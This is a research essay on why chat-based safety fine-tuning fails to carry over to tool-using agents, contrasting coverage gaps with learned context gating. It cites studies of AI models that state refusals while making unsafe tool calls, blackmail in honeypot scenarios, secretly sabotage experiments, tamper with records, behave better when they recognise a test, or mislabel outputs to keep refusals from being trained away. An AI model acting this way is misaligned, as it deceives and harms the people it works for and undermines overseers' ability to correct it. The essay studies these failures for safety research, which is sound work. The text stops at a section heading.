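# Why safety fine-tuning fails to transfer: gaps in training coverage or conditions learned in training

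## The problem and its two explanations

Safety fine-tuning is further training that developers give a language model so that it declines harmful requests and avoids harmful actions. Most of this training uses conversations, in which a user writes a request and the model replies. Developers also deploy the same models as agents that can call tools, such as functions that look up a record, change a grade or wire money. The safe behaviour learned in conversation is often weak or absent when the model has tools. This is an example of non-transfer, in which a behaviour trained in one context is weak or missing in another where people want it. Context means everything the model sees around a request, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the format, the tools, the language and the persona.

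Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matched requests, once as plain chat and again with tools available. In chat, all five refused to pull a student's full academic history and send it to a private email address without going through the access procedure. With tools available, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to "quietly" pull a patient's full record without an access request. The model wrote that it could not do so, but in the same turn it called the retrieval tool with the option for protected health information switched on. Across the benchmark, the models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. On the ordinary tool version, they made unsafe calls for 10% to 52% of the requests they had each refused in chat. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, describe the same mismatch between reply and action in a frontier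 model, which said it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried and exported restricted clinical data.

Behaviour differs between the two contexts, but it is much less clear why. In Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, the tool versions name specific tools and the chat versions do not, so the wording changes along with the tools. This makes the difference harder to interpret.

### How a chat model comes about

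During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The model can then continue a document, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that early models of this kind had no explicit interface for following instructions. Developers add one through supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on example requests paired with the replies they want.

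Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes after that. In the recipe of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to give a score to any pair of prompt and response, and then adjusted the language model to produce responses with higher scores. They also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. In simplified form, the quantity to maximise for a prompt x and a response y is

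r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

where r is the score, π the model in training, π_SFT the supervised model and β the weight of the penalty. Both terms depend on the prompts that the developers chose to include. On any other prompt there is no score and no penalty, and what the model does there depends on the weights it started from and on how far the changes made elsewhere happen to carry over.

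### Measuring transfer

Let B(c) be the safe-behaviour rate in context c: the share of harmful requests, posed in that context, on which the model behaves safely. Write B₀(c) for the rate just before the safety training in question and B₁(c) for the rate just after it. The gain in a context is B₁(c) − B₀(c), and the transfer ratio compares two gains:

T = [ B₁(new) − B₀(new) ] / [ B₁(trained) − B₀(trained) ]

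In an invented example, safety training in chat raises the rate of safe behaviour from 20% to 95% in chat, but only from 25% to 30% with tools. T is the 5-point gain with tools divided by the 75-point gain in chat, or about 0.07. A T of 1 would mean that the new context gained as much as the trained one, and a negative T would mean that safe behaviour became less common in the new context.

Computing the ratio T requires measurements from before the training, which evaluations of finished models lack. In another invented example, training raises safety from 60% to 95% in chat and from 15% to 50% in tool use. The finished model is 45 points less safe with tools, yet transfer is perfect because both contexts gained 35 points. Gupta and colleagues measured their range of 10% to 52% on finished models, so nobody can compute T from it. T is also unstable when the gain in the trained context is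 small, and a new context that starts at 90% has only 10 points left to gain. T also depends on what the evaluator counts as safe. Cohere's Command R 7B, at the low end of the range just given, called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests under ordinary tool prompts, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Much of its apparent safety comes from rarely using tools.

### Two explanations for one number

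A coverage gap could explain the ratio of 0.07. A coverage gap is a set of contexts that safety training did not reach, where the model falls back on earlier behaviour. All the updates came from chat prompts. On this explanation, they changed the computation that produces chat replies and left the computation that selects tool calls nearly unchanged, with a spillover of only 5 points. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives this type of explanation for the blackmail that Anthropic's Claude 4 committed in fictional test scenarios.

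The failure could also come from learned context gating, in which training makes a surface feature of the context, such as a fixed phrase or the presence of tool definitions, switch a behaviour on or off. For example, the model may have learned a way of refusing that would work with tools, but also a component that lets the refusal take effect only when it detects that the prompt contains no tool definitions. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this dependence on a cue conditionalization. They point out that when a fine-tuned model seems barely changed under a new system prompt, the training may have failed, or it may have succeeded only for the prompt used in training.

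The arithmetic cannot separate the two. Both can be written as

B₁(c) = B₀(c) + g(c) · D

with D the full effect of training (75 points in the example), g(chat) = 1 and g(tools) = 0.07. If gating is the right explanation, g corresponds to something inside the model that reads the cue. If there is a coverage gap, g merely summarises how far the updates happened to reach. The values are identical.

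Observing that the model's behaviour "is conditional on" the presence of tools doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because both describe a model that is safe in one context and unsafe in another. Riché and Warncke define conditionalization by behaviour alone. They call a trait conditionalized to a pattern if the model expresses it substantially more strongly with the pattern than across a diverse set of prompts without it. This definition suits their purpose of warning experimenters about a confounder, but the invented model meets it whichever explanation is true. Learned context gating is the narrower claim that training produced a component that detects the cue and switches the behaviour. If that component exists, changing only the cue should change the behaviour a lot, and forcing the switch in a tool context should bring out safe tool use that the model already has. If there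 is only a coverage gap, the model has no switch to force and no safe tool use to bring out.

Some cases will fall between the two explanations. A conditionalized behaviour can still spread partly to other prompts, and Riché and Warncke expect it to be strongest on those closest to the training prompt. But we would also expect a coverage gap to produce a gradual decline with distance. The case for gating is strongest when one small feature makes a large difference and other changes of similar size make little.

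Other explanations are also possible. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, attributes part of the loss of refusals to dilution, meaning that the harmful intent of the original request becomes less salient as tool output accumulates in the context. Repeating the request and the image just before the final response restored some of the refusals. A model could fail in this way even if its safety training had included tools and had not tied refusal to any cue.

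### Three training situations

What the training data contained does not by itself decide between the explanations, but it does change how likely each one is.

In the simplest case, safety training never covered the new context. Suppose the safety data are all chat, but the deployed model has tools. Tool use differs from chat in many ways at once: the instructions are longer, the output is a structured call, and there may be no user waiting for a reply. No training example showed the model how to choose safely among tool calls, which explains the failure without assuming that the model learned to behave safely only under certain conditions.

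Sometimes a cue is constant in training even though nothing rewards the model for relying on it. For example, every training example might include the same system prompt, which the developers then remove at deployment. A model that behaves safely everywhere and one that behaves safely only under that prompt have the same training loss, so the data don't favour either. The same is true of chat-only training, where the absence of tools is constant. But when only a fixed prompt is removed, the new context calls for the same behaviour the model learned, so a sharp drop is hard to attribute to a skill it never acquired. Riché and Warncke found that in most of their setups, training with fixed prompts unrelated to the task weakened some trained traits once the prompts were removed, though in one setup the traits generalized better.

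Contrast data are different in kind. These are training examples that show different behaviour when the cue is absent, and with them the model gains by reading the cue. A simplified calculation gives the size of the gain. Let each example come down to a choice between behaviours A and B, and let a share q of the examples, exactly those with the cue, demonstrate A. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated behaviour. A model that cannot tell the examples apart does best to choose A with probability q every time, for an average loss of

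H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

A model that reads the cue can reduce the loss from H(q) to zero. With a constant system prompt, the cue is on every example, so q is 1 and H(q) is 0. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of recipes that contain a poisonous ingredient if and only if the dish contains fish or seafood. In the version with 20% poisonous recipes, H(0.2) is about 0.72 bits per recipe. Only the type of dish indicates whether the recipe should be poisonous, so training steadily pushes the model towards using the dish type.

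Developers can create contrast data without meaning to. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training data as separate chunks, each collected to teach one behaviour and each with accidental regularities of format and phrasing. The chunks show that a behaviour should occur, but rarely show exactly when it should and shouldn't. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13 and answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Some feature of the question had evidently triggered a habit of rebuttal.

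Something similar could happen with tools. Suppose a developer trains refusals in chat and separately trains the model to complete harmless tasks with tools. Refusals then occur in the training data only when tools are absent. Unless the model judges the harmfulness of requests perfectly, the presence of tools helps it predict that it should comply. A training set with no harmful tool requests can therefore both leave a coverage gap and give the model an incentive to gate refusals on the absence of tools.

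### The baseline for "falling back"

The claim that a model falls back on earlier behaviour needs a reference point. The starting checkpoint, which is the model just before the safety training in question, is better for measurement than the pretraining prior, which writers often use. The pretraining prior is how the model would behave in a given context after pretraining alone. Several stages of training usually lie between the two.

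The choice of baseline changes the ratio. Suppose that in the invented example the raw pretrained model behaved safely on 5% of harmful requests in both contexts, and instruction training then raised this to the 20% and 25% from which the safety training began. Measured against the raw model, the gains are 90 and 25 points, and the ratio is 0.28. Measured against the starting checkpoint, it is 0.07. The comparison with the raw model includes a 20-point gain in tool use that came from instruction training rather than safety training. A raw model is also hard to test with tools, because it may not treat the request as something to act on.

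Dubiński and colleagues illustrated this with a real model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on insecure code, which makes a model give harmful answers on many unrelated topics, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After that, the model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, 0.41% of its answers were harmful, most visibly on two of the eight test questions. That rate is low, but GPT-4o without the extra fine-tuning gave no harmful answers, so the behavior came from the insecure-code stage. A comparison with the original model alone would not have identified that source.

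Most models that researchers work with have a history of this sort. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) started with four models that had already been through safety training, and found that 84% of the gains from a further round remained after later training for helpfulness. This ratio compares gains over time rather than across contexts, and it too describes what one round added to models that were already partly safe. Once an experimenter knows that tool behaviour has stayed at the level of the starting checkpoint, a comparison with the raw pretrained model can still help show whether that level comes from pretraining or from a stage between pretraining and the checkpoint.

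### Conditions that people want

A model's behaviour can properly depend on context. Murray and colleagues observe that a model cannot both refuse a request and fulfil it, so it has to learn when to do which. An agent must make finer distinctions, because the same tool call can be proper in one situation and forbidden in another. Some of the tools in the benchmark of Gupta and colleagues have a field for an approval ticket, and a call breaks the rule if the model leaves the field empty or fills it with something like "skip_approval". The safety prompt that Cartagena and Teixeira tested instructs the model to check, before any tool call, that the action is authorised and appropriate to its role. An agent that acts when authorised and declines otherwise is correctly gated on context. For B(c), the evaluator must therefore score behaviour against what each context permits, and must not count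 every refusal as safe.

Problems arise when a model responds to a surface feature instead of the condition that people had in mind. In one of Gupta and colleagues' transcripts, a user claims to be a senior physician with override access and tells Gemma 3 27B to retrieve a restricted patient record. Nothing in the request supports the claim, but the model retrieves the record without objection. It may have treated the claim as authorisation, or it may have called the tool because it was available. To find out which, one would have to give the model the same request without the claim.

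## How missing coverage lets earlier behaviour return

A model uses the same parameters in every context, so safety training in chat could change its behaviour everywhere. A coverage gap arises when the behaviour changes mostly in the contexts that the training covered. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen.

Let f(c) be the log-odds of safe behaviour in context c, which is log [B(c) / (1 − B(c))]. Log-odds of 0 mean that the model behaves safely half the time, and higher values mean safer behaviour. Suppose a developer takes one small training step on an example of safe behaviour in context a, such as chat. The log-odds in any context c then change by approximately

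Δf(c) ≈ η · (1 − B(a)) · [ ∇f(a) · ∇f(c) ]

where η is the step size and ∇f(c) lists how strongly each parameter affects f(c). The product in square brackets, the overlap, measures how far the two contexts depend on the same parameters in the same way. If refusing in chat and declining a tool call have a large overlap, chat training improves both. If the overlap is near zero, tool behaviour stays where it was. The factor 1 − B(a) shrinks as the model becomes safe in chat, so the updates fade even if the model is still unsafe with tools.

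In an invented example, a model's log-odds of responding safely in chat start at −1 (27% safe), and safety training adds 5, which raises the rate to 98%. In tool use, the log-odds start at −2 (12%) and training adds only a tenth as much, so they end at −1.5 (18%). If earlier training had left tool use at +1 (73%), the same safety training would raise it to +1.5 (82%), and the chat result would be the same. When safety training has little effect in a context, the model's final behaviour there depends mostly on its earlier behaviour. A developer can therefore choose training examples that overlap more with the failing context or change how the model behaves there before safety training begins.

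Earlier behaviour can also return through learned context gating, in which the model learns to apply the trained behaviour only in certain contexts. In other contexts, it does what it would have done without that training. The return of earlier behaviour therefore doesn't show whether safety training failed because of missing coverage or a learned condition.

### Three hypotheses about blackmail

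The best-documented case is blackmail by Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Kutasov and colleagues studied it with honeypot evaluations, which are test scenarios that offer the model a tempting harmful action. In the blackmail scenario, the model manages a company's email with the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that the company will wipe it and that the employee responsible is having an affair. In a shorter version of their post, Kutasov and colleagues report a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Other scenarios give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

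Researchers considered three possible causes of this behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. It might have spread from another part of training, such as capabilities training. Or safety training might have had gaps, so that Claude never properly learned how to act in these scenarios and reverted to behaviour from pretraining. They concluded that these gaps were largely responsible.

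Anthropic's evidence suggests that Claude's blackmail came from its earlier training and that safety training failed to suppress it. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its data for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was ordinary chat without agentic tool use. Misbehaviour became rarer when the researchers improved the safety data, and also when they changed only the prior. To test whether reinforcement learning would undo such improvements, they gave three of four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model extra training on documents about Claude's intended values, kept the fourth as a baseline, and then trained all four on environments that target harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned kept their lead, and the baseline improved too. If these environments had rewarded blackmail by accident, the baseline should have become worse.

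This is good evidence against accidental rewards in the harmlessness environments, but much weaker evidence about capability training, which the run didn't include. A model might learn to pursue goals ruthlessly from rewards for finishing difficult tasks, and this experiment would not detect it. The remedies' success is also limited evidence about the cause, since enough good data could override bad behaviour whatever its origin.

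The shorter version of the post describes a more direct test, in which Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down form of their post-training, focused on alignment data, on a Haiku-class model. Misalignment in the agentic scenarios fell only slightly and levelled off early. We would expect this from the factor 1 − B(a), because the model soon behaves well in chat, and then little training signal remains to change its behaviour elsewhere. But the same curve would appear if the model had quickly learned to behave safely only when it saw no tools.

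A learned gate is not among the three hypotheses, but chat-only safety data can also produce one if capability training includes many harmless tasks that use tools. The experiments therefore need to be reexamined with this possibility in mind.

### Changing what the model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude treats the honeypot prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it with the behaviour it expects from an AI in such a story, which it probably learned from science fiction. To test this, they changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high with its own name. They infer that behaviour gets worse when the model detaches from the Claude character that safety training shaped. This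 idea is close to research on the default persona, the assistant character a chat model shows when no system prompt specifies another.

The name result could just as well come from a condition learned in training. If the model had learned to behave safely when it saw the name "Claude", we would expect changing that one word to make a large difference, as it did. The difference may also predate safety training, because pretraining text about Claude may already describe a well-behaved assistant. Running the same scenarios on the checkpoint from before safety training would help test this. If the name made no difference there, safety training must have introduced the dependence.

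The researchers then changed the prior itself through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), further training on generated documents that resemble pretraining text. They gave a pretrained model Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) and had it write stories about an AI that behaves as the constitution describes. The stories did not target blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on generic chat transcripts. This model showed significantly less misalignment on the honeypots than one trained without the stories.

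Larger document sets had larger effects. A set of more than 300 million tokens, mostly documents about the constitution, reduced blackmail from over 60% to 25%. With more emphasis on positive stories, the rate fell from 65% to 19%. About 12,000 of the stories portrayed good mental health, such as an AI setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot failures by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content was necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

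These results show that the prior matters in an agentic context, but they provide little evidence about whether Claude 4 had a gate. The experimental models received only a modest amount of generic chat data after the documents, so they had little safety training for a gate to switch off. Even in a fully trained and gated model, a better prior would improve behaviour whenever the gate was closed. The documents also changed the models less completely than one might infer from the blackmail rates. When the researchers asked what Claude believes and then what the model itself believes, the answers differed, even in Claude Opus 4.5, because the models had partly learned about a character without fully adopting its views.

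Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, controlled the prior more strictly by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the text about AI. They asked the models thousands of questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. On questions that had matching synthetic documents, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, at about 1% of the training data, reduced it to 9%. On questions without matching documents, the added documents reduced the rate from 40% to 6%.

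All the models then went through the same post-training, which included 150,000 safety examples in its supervised stage. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic content, while the questions concerned deception and power-seeking. This mismatch amounts to a coverage gap in subject matter. One result fits less well with the idea that models fall back on earlier behaviour. Training on documents about misaligned AI raised the rate to 51% before post-training, but afterwards that model did better than the ordinary one. If post-training had simply left the models' earlier tendencies in place, that model should still have done worse.

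The effect of a changed prior can also weaken on tests that are less like the training documents. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked as expected. But on most chat tests the aligned and misaligned documents gave similar results, and on agentic tests the three copies' averages did not differ significantly.

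Blackmail was one of the exceptions, where the aligned documents helped more. On the chat tests, both kinds of document gave scores equal to or better than no documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may work mainly by making alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaves. That would be different from replacing a bad expectation with a good one. The result does not directly contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who trained different models and used documents that discuss a constitution at length. But it means that stories about good AI are not a reliable remedy in every agentic context.

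### Training near the failure and far from it

The most obvious way to close a coverage gap is to train on the context where the model fails. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, sampled responses and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts, which totalled 30 million tokens, reduced its average misalignment over the three honeypots only from 22% to 15%.

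We would expect a larger improvement under both explanations, because the data covered almost exactly the right context and showed safe behaviour in the presence of any cue that might have switched it off. The improvement may have been smaller partly because the model had written the transcripts itself. It already resisted most of the time, so many examples taught it to do what it already did. In the calculation above, this corresponds to a small 1 − B(a).

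The content of the responses also mattered. For another version of the dataset, the researchers generated responses with added system prompt instructions, such as to operate transparently and respect established rules, then removed the instructions before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often, whereas earlier ones had simply ignored the harmful option. Training on the best version reduced misalignment to about 3%, and enlarging the dataset to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The scenarios were of the same kind throughout, so covering more contexts can't explain the improvement from 15% to 3%.

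Training on near-copies of the test scenarios also mostly affected behaviour in similar situations, and did not improve results on a separate automated assessment of alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose production training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed in the tests. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. The simplest interpretation is that the training had less effect the more a situation differed from the ones it covered.

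Some evidence suggests that a condition learned in training also contributed. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in an evaluation raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7% in the same scenario. Some of the model's restraint therefore seems to have depended on recognising a test, but most did not, because the model still refrained in about 93% of runs. Suppressing the representations might also have raised the rate by disturbing other computations.

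The most surprising dataset in *Teaching Claude Why*, called "difficult advice", consisted only of chat. In it, a user asks Claude for help with a situation where they could achieve a reasonable goal by violating a norm or evading oversight. In one example, the cybersecurity architect of a power grid asks whether to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to set the limit itself, asks what went wrong in an earlier accident and suggests ways to speed up approval. The dilemma in these chats is the user's, unlike in the honeypots, where the model faces it and has to act.

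Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misalignment as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies, which implies a final misalignment rate of about 1%. The post's introduction gives the rate as zero, but the detailed results fit 1% better. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each response to match the constitution more closely. Without that step, misalignment was 19%, which Kutasov and colleagues describe as a 19-fold difference. Omitting an earlier revision of the prompts raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the error bars.

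This is hard to reconcile with a strict gate between chat and agentic work. If chat training strengthened only a behaviour that switches off when tools are present, more chat data should have left misalignment at about 22%. There could still be a gate that depends on another cue, such as the system prompt. The power-grid example has a system prompt that gives Claude a role and responsibilities, much as a honeypot does, while most of the older chat environments had a short system prompt or none. Training with prompts that assign a role could have weakened a gate that depended on them. The advice data might also have taught Claude a way of weighing harmful options that an existing gate did not affect.

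The same result is evidence against the view that safety training must cover every context. None of the advice examples showed an AI acting alone with tools, yet behaviour in that setting improved greatly. A difference in format is therefore a poor guide to whether training in one context will transfer to another. Advising someone against blackmail and deciding not to commit it may rely on many of the same parameters, even if one ends in a reply and the other in an email. When explaining its decisions in the blackmail scenario after the training, the model listed its options and rejected blackmail as manipulative and unethical.

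How far this effect reached depended heavily on the answers. Without their final rewriting, nearly all the benefit disappeared, even though the prompts and format were the same. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) also found transfer without complete coverage. Training on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits improved alignment beyond the domains in the training data.

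In their last experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tools to chat training without requiring the model to use them. They started with a supervised fine-tuned version of the base model under Claude Sonnet 4 and trained it on different mixes of reinforcement learning environments. The original environments mostly contained a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt (a prompt meant to get around refusals). The new versions kept the user's message but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described situations where helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and the model was always talking to a human.

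When the researchers mixed these environments into the training, honeypot results improved faster. The results section describes the improvement in the rate of progress as "small but significant", which is more careful than the introduction's claim that adding the environments "substantially reduced" misalignment.

This experiment fits both explanations. The new environments widen coverage because they look more like the honeypots. They also break the correlation between safe behaviour and the absence of tools, which would weaken a condition learned from that correlation. Because the tools were useless, the model got little practice in choosing safe tool calls, which slightly favours the idea that breaking the correlation helped. But the system prompts changed at the same time and could account for the whole effect. Adding the tools and the system prompts separately would distinguish their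 effects.

### Identical fine-tuning after different documents

The prior is a starting point for fine-tuning, but it can also change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training a model on documents about its intended values before fine-tuning it on examples of behaviour. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave.

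In the simplest experiment, researchers trained two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents explaining the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical examples of the preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political and cultural positions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly, so the same cheese examples had strengthened different values depending on the earlier documents.

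The documents changed both the starting behaviour and the overlap between contexts in the earlier calculation. Learning to choose cream cheese affected one copy's choice of transport and the other copy's political opinions. The cheese data were consistent with both outcomes, so they could not determine which one the model would learn.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. Their spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations, but in the tests the model acted as a company's email agent. It discovered that it might be replaced and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this.

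Training on documents and then fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 68% to 5% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning, left it at 48% and 14%. With the documents, fine-tuning needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples for a similar result, depending on the model and the type of data. On Qwen3-32B, however, fine-tuning on enough examples with written reasoning worked as well without the documents, and misalignment came close to zero either way.

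These results are evidence against the view that chat-only safety data always create a gate. The fine-tuning examples never included tools, but the safe behaviour transferred much better in models that had already been trained on the documents. A gate could still explain the weak transfer in the other models. If so, whether it formed depended on what the model had learned before fine-tuning as well as on the correlations in the safety data.

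Li and colleagues also compared specs that explain their rules with specs that contain more rules. Both improved on a short list of rules. Models sometimes failed by reinterpreting their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the short list, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. Developers can therefore reduce failures by covering more cases explicitly, but in this comparison explaining the rules prevented more of this misuse than adding rules did.

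de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the value of reasons in a simpler setting. They trained Qwen3-4B to put the final answer to maths questions in a box, and then asked it for things like gift advice and technical instructions. It boxed only 10.3% of these answers. When they added the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}" to each training response, the rate rose to 94.5%.

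All the examples were about maths, so the subject was a constant cue, and the model trained on examples alone seems to have treated boxing as part of answering maths questions. The added sentence changed this because a model that has just written that it always boxes its answers tends to go on to box them. Boxing reached 97.4% even when the researchers excluded the boxed answer from the training loss, so the model did not need direct training on the box. Much of the step from the sentence to the box must have come from abilities it already had.

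However, a sentence that gave no reason also helped. When the researchers used "This is one question from a larger set of problems" instead, the model boxed 62.5% of its non-maths answers. Other filler sentences gave rates from 21.5% upwards. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. The finding suggests some caution about Kutasov and colleagues' results, because their rewritten answers could have helped partly through changes in wording or structure, not only through better reasons.

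The researchers found a similar pattern for concern for animal welfare and self-preservation (arguing against being shut down). Training on responses with a more explicit rationale produced more of the trait in new situations, whether or not the trait was desirable. This comparison isolated the effect of the rationale less well than the boxing experiment did, because the control responses still gave practical reasons.

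De la Fuente and Conmy also saw earlier behaviour return during further training. They took two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had released, one with the documents before alignment fine-tuning and one without, and trained both on generic, harmless examples. Misalignment rose back towards its original level in both. At the worst point, the version without documents had lost 88% of its improvement and the version with documents 39%. The exact sizes are uncertain because each version was run only once. Still, these examples could restore much of the old behaviour, which suggests that alignment fine-tuning had suppressed it without removing it.

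### How newer models behave

Kutasov and colleagues report that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original evaluation. In a small replication of published blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) also reports no harmful actions from four recent models by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The paper attributes this to training that now accounts for publicly known scenarios. If that is correct, a perfect score may reflect training on similar scenarios and be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Results on newer tests are therefore more informative. On *AM-Bench* (2026), one such test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and gave full reasoning for it in 99.5% of scenarios.

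Lynch and colleagues simulated realistic deployments to look for new failures, running each scenario 20 times per model. In one, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never sabotaged it secretly, but in 13 runs it interfered without permission and told the team. In another scenario, a company founder asks an agent to help conceal a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

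If safety training still has gaps, we would expect new failures in unfamiliar settings. But the researchers searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so these rates do not show how often such behaviour would occur in normal use. We also can't tell from them whether a failing model lacked relevant training or had learned to behave safely only under other conditions.

Some failures do not look like a return to pretraining behaviour. In one experiment, a model had to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told in the prompt that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When told instead that the label "compliant" would be used in this way, it gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases.

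Models from other developers made this error in 1.1% to 14.4% of cases under the original wording, though the refusals came from Claude and concerned issues that Claude models tend to care about. Here, a value that safety training probably encouraged carried over to a new task, but it led the model to give a false answer. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, usually because it declined to choose one.

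## How a fixed prompt can confine what is learned

When every safety example has the same system prompt, the model can end up safer with that prompt than without it, even though nothing in the data rewards relying on it. Training strengthens whatever helps produce the demonstrated answer, and that can include the model's response to a prompt that is always present.

### A toy model of shared credit

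A toy model with invented numbers shows how the credit divides. Let the log-odds of safe behaviour be

f = −2 + w + v₁x₁ + … + vₖxₖ

where each x is 1 if a particular cue is present and 0 if it is absent. The shared weight w affects every context, while each v affects only contexts that contain its cue. All these weights start at zero, so the model starts at −2 (12% safe) everywhere. A developer then trains it on safe examples that contain all k cues, until the log-odds on those examples reach 4 (98% safe).

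Gradient descent updates each weight in proportion to its influence on the log-odds. On these examples the shared weight and the cue weights have the same influence, so they receive the same updates and stay equal. The total rise of 6 splits into equal parts:

w = v₁ = … = vₖ = 6 / (k + 1)

When training includes one cue, w is 3. Without that cue, the log-odds of a safe response are 1, a probability of 73%. When training includes five cues, w is only 1, and without any of them the log-odds are −1, a probability of 27%. Both models have a 98% probability of responding safely on every training example. A model with w = 6 and cue weights of zero would do equally well on those examples, but gradient descent starting from zero doesn't find it.

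Some cues account for more than an equal share of what is learned. If the model represents a cue with a value of 2 instead of 1, the cue's weight gets updates twice as large and each unit of weight has twice the effect, so the cue contributes as much as four ordinary ones. Without that cue, the model then behaves safely 31% of the time.

Both explanations for non-transfer apply to this toy model. Each v makes behaviour depend on a cue, which is a weak form of learned context gating. The 27% also follows from the overlap calculation for coverage gaps, since a context without the five cues shares only one of the six weights with the training examples. When a cue never varies in training, a weak gate and a partial coverage gap can be the same thing.

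### Adding examples without the cue

The result changes if the training data also include examples without the cue. In the version with one cue, the behavior shown in those examples determines both weights.

| Examples without the cue show | w | v | Safe without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (there are none) | 3 | 3 | 73% |
| the opposite behaviour (2% safe) | −2 | 8 | 2% |
| the starting behaviour (12% safe) | 0 | 6 | 12% |
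| safe behaviour (98% safe) | 6 | 0 | 98% |

In every row the model is 98% safe when the cue is present. If the cue-free examples show the opposite behaviour, training makes the model less safe than it started when the cue is absent. If they repeat the model's starting behaviour, they stop safety from spreading to other contexts. This happens because examples with the cue initially raise the shared weight, but examples without it bring that weight back to zero, and the cue weight grows until it accounts for the whole increase in safety.

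The 12% in that case is the same figure we would see in a context that training never covered, but training did cover this context and taught the model to keep its original behaviour there. When the cue-free examples are safe, the model has to learn the safe behaviour through the shared weight, and the cue becomes useless.

### Inoculation prompting

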